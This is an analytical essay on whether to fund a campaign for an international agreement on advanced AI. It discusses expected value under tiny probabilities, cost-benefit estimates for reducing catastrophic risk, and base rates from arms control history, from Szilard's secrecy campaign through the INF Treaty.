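Expected value can still guide decisions about a treaty with a 1% chance of coming into force. People buy insurance and refuse medical procedures because of 1% risks, and any threshold that ruled out the treaty would also rule out those precautions. An individual donor's decision is harder because one gift changes the probability so little. The hypothetical $20 million campaign for an agreement on advanced AI would raise the agreement's chance by 0.3 percentage points. If every dollar contributes equally, a $7 gift raises it by about one in a billion.

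Suppose every donor ignores chances below one in a million. About three million gifts of $7 would pay for the whole campaign and raise the agreement's chance by 0.3 points, but each donor would treat their own gift as worthless because its effect falls below the cutoff. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) finds it difficult to reject mainstream work on the long-term future because of its small chances without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he also calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance were one in a quadrillion.

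Another reason a threshold may not apply to the $7 gift is that the gift makes a small difference to a probability that is not itself small. It raises the agreement's chance from 2% to very slightly more. As Tarsney points out, a rule that ignores unlikely outcomes has no effect here, so dismissing the gift would require a rule that ignores small differences in probability.

Such a rule leads to disaster if people apply it often enough. Suppose there are a million equally likely futures, and humanity survives in all of them. Someone who always prefers saving one life to avoiding a one-in-a-million increase in the risk of extinction will accept extinction in one more of these futures each time they save a life. After a million such choices, humanity dies out in every future. Tarsney proves more generally that if there is always some better outcome, people who systematically prefer sure improvements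 to small shifts in probability will end up with circular preferences.

A common reply is that a threshold should apply to the joint effort. The $7 donor would first ask whether the campaign as a whole has a reasonable chance of making a difference. If it does, the donor would calculate the gift's value as usual, however small its share. This reply works when contributions add up. The mugger's victims can't use it, because his promises would all fail for the same reason, and handing over a billion wallets would be no more likely than handing over one to give him magic powers.

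However, the test's result depends on which group we count the gift in. The gift is part of a campaign that adds 0.3 points, but also part of a diplomatic effort with a 2.3% chance of success and of AI safety work in general. A hopeless project could pass if we counted it in a large enough group, so the group should include only people who pursue the same goal by the same route. Even then, one more gift may add almost nothing, like one more purchase from the T-shirt printer. The test shows only whether a donor may rely on the expected value calculation, which the donor still has to do. With probabilities this small, the calculation's result also depends on whether the gift is more likely to help than to do harm.

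Funders rarely need a probability threshold to choose among large projects, because they can compare the projects with each other. Suppose one project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance at the same cost. The value of preventing extinction is the same for both, so it cancels out, and the second project is a thousand times better in expectation. A funder with enough one-in-a-thousand options can turn down the one-in-a-million project without settling any debate about fanaticism. The comparison doesn't help someone choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, because that choice depends on how valuable preventing extinction is.

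### How far ordinary stakes go

Arguments for reducing existential risk often rest on the huge number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. With stakes like these, almost any probability of success looks large enough to justify an intervention.

The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Surviving this century is worth less if later centuries are dangerous too. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% in every century. Humanity would then survive nine centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk entirely would raise the average to 10, a gain of one century. The gain is the same at any constant level of risk, because a higher risk also means a shorter future to protect.

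The calculation changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 10% this century and 0.1% in every later one, eliminating this century's risk adds 100 centuries on average. The value is therefore astronomical only if humanity soon becomes, and remains, much safer. Someone who expects a solution to alignment to bring lasting safety has a reason to believe this will happen, but someone who expects a long series of equally dangerous technologies doesn't.

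The case for acting on AI can also be made without appealing to the distant future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. They estimate that a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume the measures would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than nine billion people, this would lower each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Even if all the benefits arrive after 10 years and are discounted at 7%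 a year, they are worth $646 billion.

About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The weak point is the reduction in risk, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. The measures are also a long shot, since cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points gives them only a 0.1% chance of preventing such a catastrophe in that decade.

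Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones says many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount could justify spending about 5% of GDP annually, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1% is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

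The same method applies to the $20 million campaign, which would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by 2.4 basis points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the campaign would save about 79,000 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life and with the same 7% discount, the benefit is about $280 billion, or 14,000 times the campaign's cost. The agreement itself would also have costs, such as delayed medicines and slower growth. If these came to $10 trillion for the United States, raising the chance of the agreement by 0.3 percentage points would add an expected cost of $30 billion, still far below the benefit.

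Cost-benefit analysis assumes that a small chance of saving everyone is as good as saving the corresponding number of people for certain. A donor who dislikes the prospect of making no difference would object. But the calculation does not require fanaticism, because it counts only people already alive in one country. It also does not justify unlimited sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not base policy on the value of future generations, because that could demand extreme sacrifices for minute reductions in risk, and voters would not accept them. By the ordinary standard, the campaign could be less than a ten-thousandth as effective as the example assumes and still be worth its cost. If it made catastrophe more likely, it would not be worth its cost, however favorable the other figures were.

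## How often arms control and technological restraint have succeeded

The worked example used an invented 2% chance that the agreement on advanced AI would come into force. A funder who needs a real figure can start from a base rate and adjust it for how AI differs.

To estimate a base rate, the funder defines success and sets a deadline, lists comparable attempts before looking at how they ended, and counts the successes. Small samples need a correction, because ten failures in a row don't prove that success is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. After ten attempts with no successes, the estimated chance that the next one succeeds is therefore 1 in 12, or about 8%, and after thirty it is about 3%.

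The harder task is choosing which past cases count as similar. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so more than 70% of those programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. Among proposals to abolish nuclear weapons worldwide, the success rate is zero. The first figure helps predict whether one government will drop its programme, and the second helps predict whether all the rivals will disarm together.

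A treaty on AI has to clear two hurdles. Rival states must agree to it, and it must then change what they do.

### Why rivals seldom agree

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons because inspectors learn about more than compliance. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. According to the paper, two rivals that limited their weapons could often save money and still settle their disputes on the same terms. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why they don't, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

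In their model, one state can try to arm in secret while another watches. If the attempt succeeds, the new weapons become obvious. If it fails, monitoring may still detect it. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the first state keeps its promise if:

Chance that cheating comes to light × most the deal can offer ≥ expected gain from new weapons − cost of the attempt

Suppose new weapons would be worth 100 to this state, an attempt to build them costs 2 and succeeds 10% of the time, and the deal can offer at most 30. Cheating would gain the state 8 on average, so to deter it, cheating must be exposed at least 27% of the time. Success alone exposes it 10% of the time, so monitoring must catch about 19% of failed attempts. If better technology raises the chance of success to 20%, monitoring must catch 50% of them. Suppose also that inspections able to catch more than 40% would reveal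 enough to tempt the other side to attack. A deal is then possible when attempts succeed 10% of the time, but not when they succeed 20% of the time.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three rivalries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspectors because it expected the United States to use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to keep watch on Germany. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

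These rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they can't be used to estimate how often arms control fails, because Coe and Vaynman chose them for their variety. Coe and Vaynman also call arms control rare relative to all arming, including weapons that nobody tried to limit. Serious campaigns may succeed more often than this comparison suggests, since people tend to campaign where they see an opening. Political change may create some of these openings. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can make agreements possible.

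### What treaties change once they exist

More than 250,000 international treaties exist. That number doesn't measure how often negotiations succeed, because it leaves out the treaties that states never concluded, but researchers can study whether the existing treaties work.

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, reviewed quantitative evaluations of treaties. The team found 224, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, and pooled the results of the 82 stronger ones. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Where treaties did work, they seemed to do so by changing norms and expectations rather than through slower legal processes. For other kinds of treaty, enforcement was the only design choice that showed potential to improve results. Poirier and Hoffman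 pass this lesson on to policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

This evidence should lower expectations for an AI treaty, but it can't establish an exact success rate. The evaluations cover a tiny fraction of all treaties, and researchers can study only effects that leave usable data. An average can also hide a few treaties that matter a great deal, and the most important candidate is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

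### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have them in the 1970s. China tested a bomb the following year, which surprised both superpowers and pushed them to work together on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. All other members had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a vague promise that the five nuclear powers would work towards disarmament.

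Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had them first, followed by China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built weapons, then dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. More than 190 countries have joined the treaty. Only North Korea has withdrawn, in 2003, and it tested its first bomb in 2006.

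Experts expected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to fare much worse than it did. After India's test in 1974, the CIA judged that confidence in the treaty was diminishing, and in 1982 US intelligence analysts concluded that the whole system was in trouble. The treaty's original term was 25 years, and most experts thought its members were unlikely to extend it indefinitely. The members did so in 1995, without conditions, after American diplomats had lobbied governments thousands of times. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, argues that many of those who later predicted a cascade of new nuclear states paid too little attention to research on why countries had renounced the bomb.

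The treaty also came close to a serious failure. In 1991, coalition forces found that Iraq, a treaty member under inspection, had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Iraq may have been less than a year from a test. The agency then began looking for undeclared sites as well as checking declared ones, and in 1997 it approved a protocol that gave inspectors more access.

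### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

Critics argue that most members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty never wanted nuclear weapons, so the treaty only recorded decisions they had already made. The CSIS essay *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* accepts that this is possible but argues that the treaty probably helped. Inspections uncovered information that other states used when applying sanctions and making threats. Inspections may also have deterred some states from starting weapons programmes, but programmes that never began can't be counted.

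It is hard to tell from statistics whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation, because states choose whether to join. A country that doesn't want nuclear weapons has little reason not to join. A country that does want them may join under pressure from its allies, and a new government that wants them may stay in the treaty because leaving would reveal its plans. All three appear in the data as members without weapons, but the treaty restrains only the last two. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites a tally of 13 quantitative studies, of which six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

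In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for differences between countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and those that don't. They estimated how likely each country was to join in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. The annual chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so some of this gap may reflect motives that Fuhrmann and Lupu couldn't measure. But even if hidden motives explained half of the gap, membership would still cut the annual chance by about 40%. Their checks suggest that an unmeasured factor would need to have quite a large effect to reverse the direction of the result.

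Alliances and sanctions also mattered. CSIS finds it convincing that the superpowers held back their allies during the Cold War, but notes that the treaty has outlasted it by more than 30 years. Sanctions are harder to assess, because leaders who expect them may never start a programme. A roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, credits the political scientist Nicholas Miller with showing where to look for this effect.

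Pressure seems to work less well once a programme exists. In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) finds from data on weapons-seeking states between 1945 and 2012 that lasting offers of cooperation did most to roll programmes back, while coercion often increased the risk of proliferation. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative similarly finds that the non-proliferation system discourages new programmes but makes existing ones less likely to end. One explanation is that governments that start despite the likely penalties are the most determined. The treaty therefore seems to have partly caused a real success, and its record is most encouraging for limits set before a state has invested heavily.

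### Agreements also end

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped their deployed long-range nuclear weapons. It expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* says President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep the central limits for another year and said he would seek an arrangement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked.

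Six months after the expiry, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has little reason to accept limits while it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press (*Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

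New START restrained two rivals for about 15 years before it expired. That would be a very good result for an AI agreement meant to buy time for research, but a failure for one that has to hold indefinitely. A base rate for success therefore needs to specify how long an agreement must last, as well as the deadline for signing it.

### Technologies that nobody built

Restraint can also happen without treaties. Maas lists technologies that governments and companies delayed or abandoned, often after people had come to see them as inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though many still need investigation.

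He argues that people underestimate how common restraint is. The weapons that arms control failed to stop are well known, but a cancelled project may appear only in a footnote, or in no public record at all. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when a government dropped it because of risk or public pressure.

Even so, many items on the list are weak evidence for campaigners, who need cases in which concern about harm to others overcame a strong incentive to continue. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous.

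AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* applies roughly that test. The three cases it investigates are geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. It estimates that not pursuing geoengineering will forgo $1 trillion to $10 trillion of value a year by mid-century, and that not running the vaccine trials during COVID-19 lost a similar amount in total, along with 100,000 to a million lives. These cases show that large incentives don't guarantee development, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody has listed the comparable technologies that went ahead.

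Failed attempts at restraint are forgotten too. Historians remember the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, but few people keep track of petitions and draft treaties that no government took up. Suppose the records show 10 successes and 40 failures, a success rate of 20%. If another 10 successes and 360 failures went unrecorded, the true rate is under 5%. If instead 30 successes and 40 failures went unrecorded, it is 33%. Forgotten successes are probably more common among projects that governments cancelled internally, and forgotten failures among public campaigns, so the forgotten failures are likely to matter more to someone judging a campaign.

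### A usable range for AI

No study measures the success rate of attempts to make rival powers limit a valuable technology. The ranges below are judgements informed by the evidence, and they are wide to allow for error.

| Comparison class | Basis | Starting range |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programmes that end without a lasting arsenal | 22 of 31 to 29 of 38 | 71% to 76% |
| Rival powers agree on a binding limit within ten years of a serious proposal | Rare overall, but more common for weapons that rivals can count from outside | 5% to 20% |
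| Such an agreement, once in force, achieves most of its aim for at least ten years | Treaties outside trade and finance mostly disappoint, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped | 20% to 50% |
| Rival powers agree and the limit works | The two previous rows multiplied | 1% to 10% |

The last row is the closest match for a treaty that would halt or tightly limit advanced AI, and by that comparison such a treaty has a low chance of success. The first row is a poor match because many of those governments dropped programmes they had only considered or no longer wanted. A partial success, such as a national reporting law, needs its own comparison class.

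The concentrated chip supply and the visibility of large data centres should raise the estimate that restraint on AI would succeed. Large data centres can be counted, as spies could count warships between the world wars.

Other features of AI should lower the estimated chance of success. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma states face when they want to restrain a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. The same data centre can train a medical model or a military one, and an inspector checking which may see commercial or military secrets. Maas adds that past restraint was easier when a technology's payoff was distant and uncertain, with no profitable uses along the way. AI already earns money at each stage. It also changes quickly, and in Coe and Vaynman's model a faster route to a dangerous capability requires closer monitoring.

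A funder can combine these adjustments by multiplying the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a factor for each. Suppose the funder starts at 3% and judges that the concentrated chip supply doubles the odds, that dual use and commercial value together cut them to a third, and that fast change halves them. The estimate falls to about 1%. If the chip supply instead multiplied the odds by six, the estimate would stay at 3%. Dual use and commercial value share one adjustment because they overlap, and separate adjustments would count much the same obstacle to the treaty twice.

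## What five unlikely arms control efforts achieved

The 1% to 10% range for a working agreement between rivals counts only full success. The expected value formula also needs figures for partial success and backfire, which depend on what past efforts achieved when they missed their goals and what harm they did. Five efforts between 1939 and 1987 left enough records to examine. For each, this section covers the odds people gave it at the time, what it achieved, whether the effort caused that result, what harm it did, and what it left for later attempts. Almost nobody wrote down a probability, so the odds have to be inferred from what participants said and did.

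### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised that if an atom struck by one neutron released two, a powerful chain reaction might follow. Two years later he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought secrecy was foreign to science and that his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

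The danger became real in January 1939, when physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to help keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard's allies weren't much more hopeful. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart quotes one of them, Victor Weisskopf: "We knew this was a hopeless thing but we thought we had to try".

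The plan to delay publication of fission research nearly worked. Fermi and Szilard had both found that fission releases neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication because the other two men at a meeting wanted to. On 31 March Weisskopf cabled the plan to Paris, where Frédéric Joliot's team was doing similar experiments. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington and the editor of the main American physics journal agreed to cooperate.

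Joliot refused within about a week. He believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. Copies would probably reach Germany anyway. The team had also seen a press release suggesting that the secret was already public in America, although the release described a different, harmless effect. Weart notes that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the scheme more plausible to the French, but Fermi had written to Joliot in February without mentioning secrecy.

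The campaign failed at the most important moment. On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

Szilard kept trying on a smaller scale. In early 1940 he withheld his own reactor calculations from publication and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to do the same with his doctoral thesis. Anderson and Fermi then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi objected angrily, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, overruled him.

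Later that year, German scientists measured the same quantity and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Szilard's link to the secrecy is strong, because Pegram acted after Szilard raised the matter, but the link from the secrecy to Germany's failure is weaker. The Germans made the mistake themselves, and nobody knows whether they would have trusted an American number or what else would have held them back.

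Wider secrecy came in June 1940, as German troops were overrunning France. Two physicists at Berkeley had published the first step towards making plutonium without seeing its importance. Gregory Breit, a physicist whom Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner had won over through many conversations, then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His plan kept the main features of the 1939 scheme, including circulating papers privately and recording their original dates. Within weeks the plan covered all American work on fission.

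The campaign did little direct harm. It strained friendships and asked young researchers to give up publications they needed for their careers, though Szilard proposed extra pay to compensate them. It is harder to say whether the campaign made the world safer, because it kept information from Hitler but also protected the American project that built the bomb.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, consultants to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a plan to put atomic energy under international control. The report assumed that inspections alone could not stop countries from building bombs, so it proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous facility. The authority would spread these facilities among countries so that none would have a large head start if the system collapsed.

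Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose as the American negotiator, changed the plan before presenting it to the United Nations in June. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a very different proposal.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control and inspection | The authority owns all mines and dangerous plants, and inspects the rest | The authority owns only dangerous plants, while private firms mine and refine under inspection | No international ownership; a UN committee checks compliance |
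| Security Council veto | No change | No veto on atomic matters, and swift punishment for violators | The veto stays, and each country punishes violations under its own laws |
| Order of steps | Countries hand over information and plants in stages, and American bombs go last | A survey of Soviet resources comes first, and American bombs go last | Countries destroy all bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |

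The order of steps was the most serious problem. Baruch's plan would have let the United States learn where Soviet uranium was and then abandon the process, having given up almost nothing. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union wasn't building bombs. Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which mattered much less. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by war, regardless of the Security Council's rules.

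The consultants believed their plan could work, but by mid-1946 hardly anyone in power still did, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). The American and Soviet governments kept negotiating largely for propaganda. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the two superpowers had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

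Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin had committed himself to a bomb by August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe was severe, because any monitoring thorough enough to reassure American officials would have looked to Soviet leaders like a guide to bombing targets. Better diplomacy therefore probably would not have saved the plan. Still, Zaidi and Dafoe warn against treating the outcome as strong evidence, because it is a single case that one large shock might have changed. One historian they cite speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in late 1945.

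The Baruch Plan did not limit anyone's weapons, but the extraordinarily ambitious idea of international ownership of a whole industry became the basis of official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. The negotiations seem to have done little harm, since both bomb programmes continued unhindered. They did cause some diplomatic friction, because Secretary of State James Byrnes offended Britain and France by dealing directly with Moscow in late 1945. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot urged the United States to threaten an atomic attack on Soviet nuclear facilities if Moscow did not accept the plan.

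The UN dissolved the commission in 1952. Five years later, governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the essay *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes as much weaker than the agency Baruch had proposed. It owns no mines or reactors, but its inspectors later became central to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1970s, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* reviewed the episode for lessons before a new round of talks on strategic arms.

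### The campaign to stop nuclear tests

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. A month after the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for all nuclear testing to stop.

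Scientists soon gave the campaign evidence that fallout was reaching people far from any test site. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission, behaves like calcium in the body, so it passes from grass to milk to children's bones. From 1958, volunteers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth for testing, and the first published results, in 1961, showed that strontium-90 levels had risen as nuclear testing increased. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

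Governments moved slowly toward a nuclear test ban, then reversed some of their progress. Experts from East and West met in Geneva in 1958 and outlined a network of monitoring stations, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that November. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb ever tested, at about 50 megatons. Talks on a permanent ban then stalled over underground tests, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would allow two or three. That May, President Kennedy told reporters he was not hopeful.

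Three months later the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where countries could detect them from a distance, but did not ban underground tests. The United States and Britain had offered a similar draft in August 1962, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. Two months after that offer, the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty's text in ten days.

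The campaign against nuclear testing probably deserves some credit for the 1963 test ban treaty, but it is hard to say how much. Fear of fallout had made testing a political problem long before the Cuban missile crisis, and the treaty banned the tests that people feared most. But those were also the tests that countries could monitor without inspectors, so the treaty might have taken the same form without the campaign. The crisis gave both leaders a reason to want an agreement. Their countries had also just completed large series of atmospheric tests, so they gave up less by stopping.

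The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, and radioactive fallout declined, although France and China did not join and continued atmospheric tests for years. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. To win the support of America's military chiefs, Kennedy promised an active programme of underground testing, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty also reduced the fallout that had brought ordinary people into the campaign, so parents who had worried about contaminated milk had little reason to protest against underground tests in Nevada.

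The treaty's preamble committed its members to seek an end to all tests. They took until 1996 to produce a comprehensive ban, and it has still not come into force.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

For decades, governments had discussed chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed to separate them and ban biological weapons first. The prospects looked poor because the Soviet Union insisted on a joint ban. It changed its position in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban the development, production and storage of an entire class of weapons.

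President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of American stocks. His officials doubted that such weapons had much military use for a country with nuclear weapons. The convention therefore didn't cause America to disarm, though it made it harder for a future president to reverse Nixon's decision. That decision may have helped make the convention possible.

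The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto an investigation. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

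The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since long before 1972 and might have expanded that work even without a treaty, so the convention is not to blame for the whole programme. Its harm was false assurance. Governments that believed the ban was working had less reason to look for violations or prepare defences. The size of this effect is unclear, since some American officials were suspicious throughout and the United States publicly raised the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1980.

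The convention also obliged its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. Those negotiations produced the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which does have inspectors. An attempt to add inspections to the biological treaty failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

### The nuclear freeze and the INF Treaty

The nuclear freeze campaign began with a proposal that Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, started drafting in December 1979. It called for the United States and the Soviet Union to both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her strategic plan allowed four years to win over peace groups, then large organisations and the general public, and finally politicians.

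Support grew much faster than she had planned. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that nearly a million people joined a demonstration in New York in June 1982, and that voters approved freeze proposals in nine of the ten states that voted on them that autumn. Support averaged 72% in 1983 polls. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution that year, but the Senate defeated one. President Reagan won re-election in 1984, and the superpowers never negotiated a freeze.

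Three years later, in December 1987, they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the campaign had not asked for. It eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. As Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021) point out in *The INF Treaty of 1987*, these were only 3% to 4% of nuclear arsenals, and the two countries could keep the warheads. The treaty went further than a freeze for one kind of missile but did not limit the others.

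Historians disagree about whether the movement helped to cause it. Wittner argues that it did, based on what officials later said about their fears. In one interview, Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, described "a huge effort" to defeat the freeze. In April 1982, shortly after senators introduced a freeze resolution, Reagan began to say publicly that nobody could win a nuclear war. His secretary of state, George Shultz, wrote in his memoirs that in the autumn of 1983 Reagan suggested proposing the elimination of all nuclear weapons to the Soviet leader if arms control remained an issue. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, met leaders of the peace movement often and later credited antiwar groups with influencing his thinking.

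Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) makes the narrower claim that protest made American governments more willing to seek arms talks. This is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the protesters having determined the outcome of the talks.

Memos in the Reagan Library confirm that the White House was worried. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes one from April 1982 in which the national security adviser, William Clark, suggested that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security challenge and opportunity. But the memos also make Reagan's new language weaker evidence of a new policy. One aide, James Cicconi, recommended adopting the word "freeze" to co-opt the movement and "win the propaganda battle", advice Reagan could have followed without intending to change his policy.

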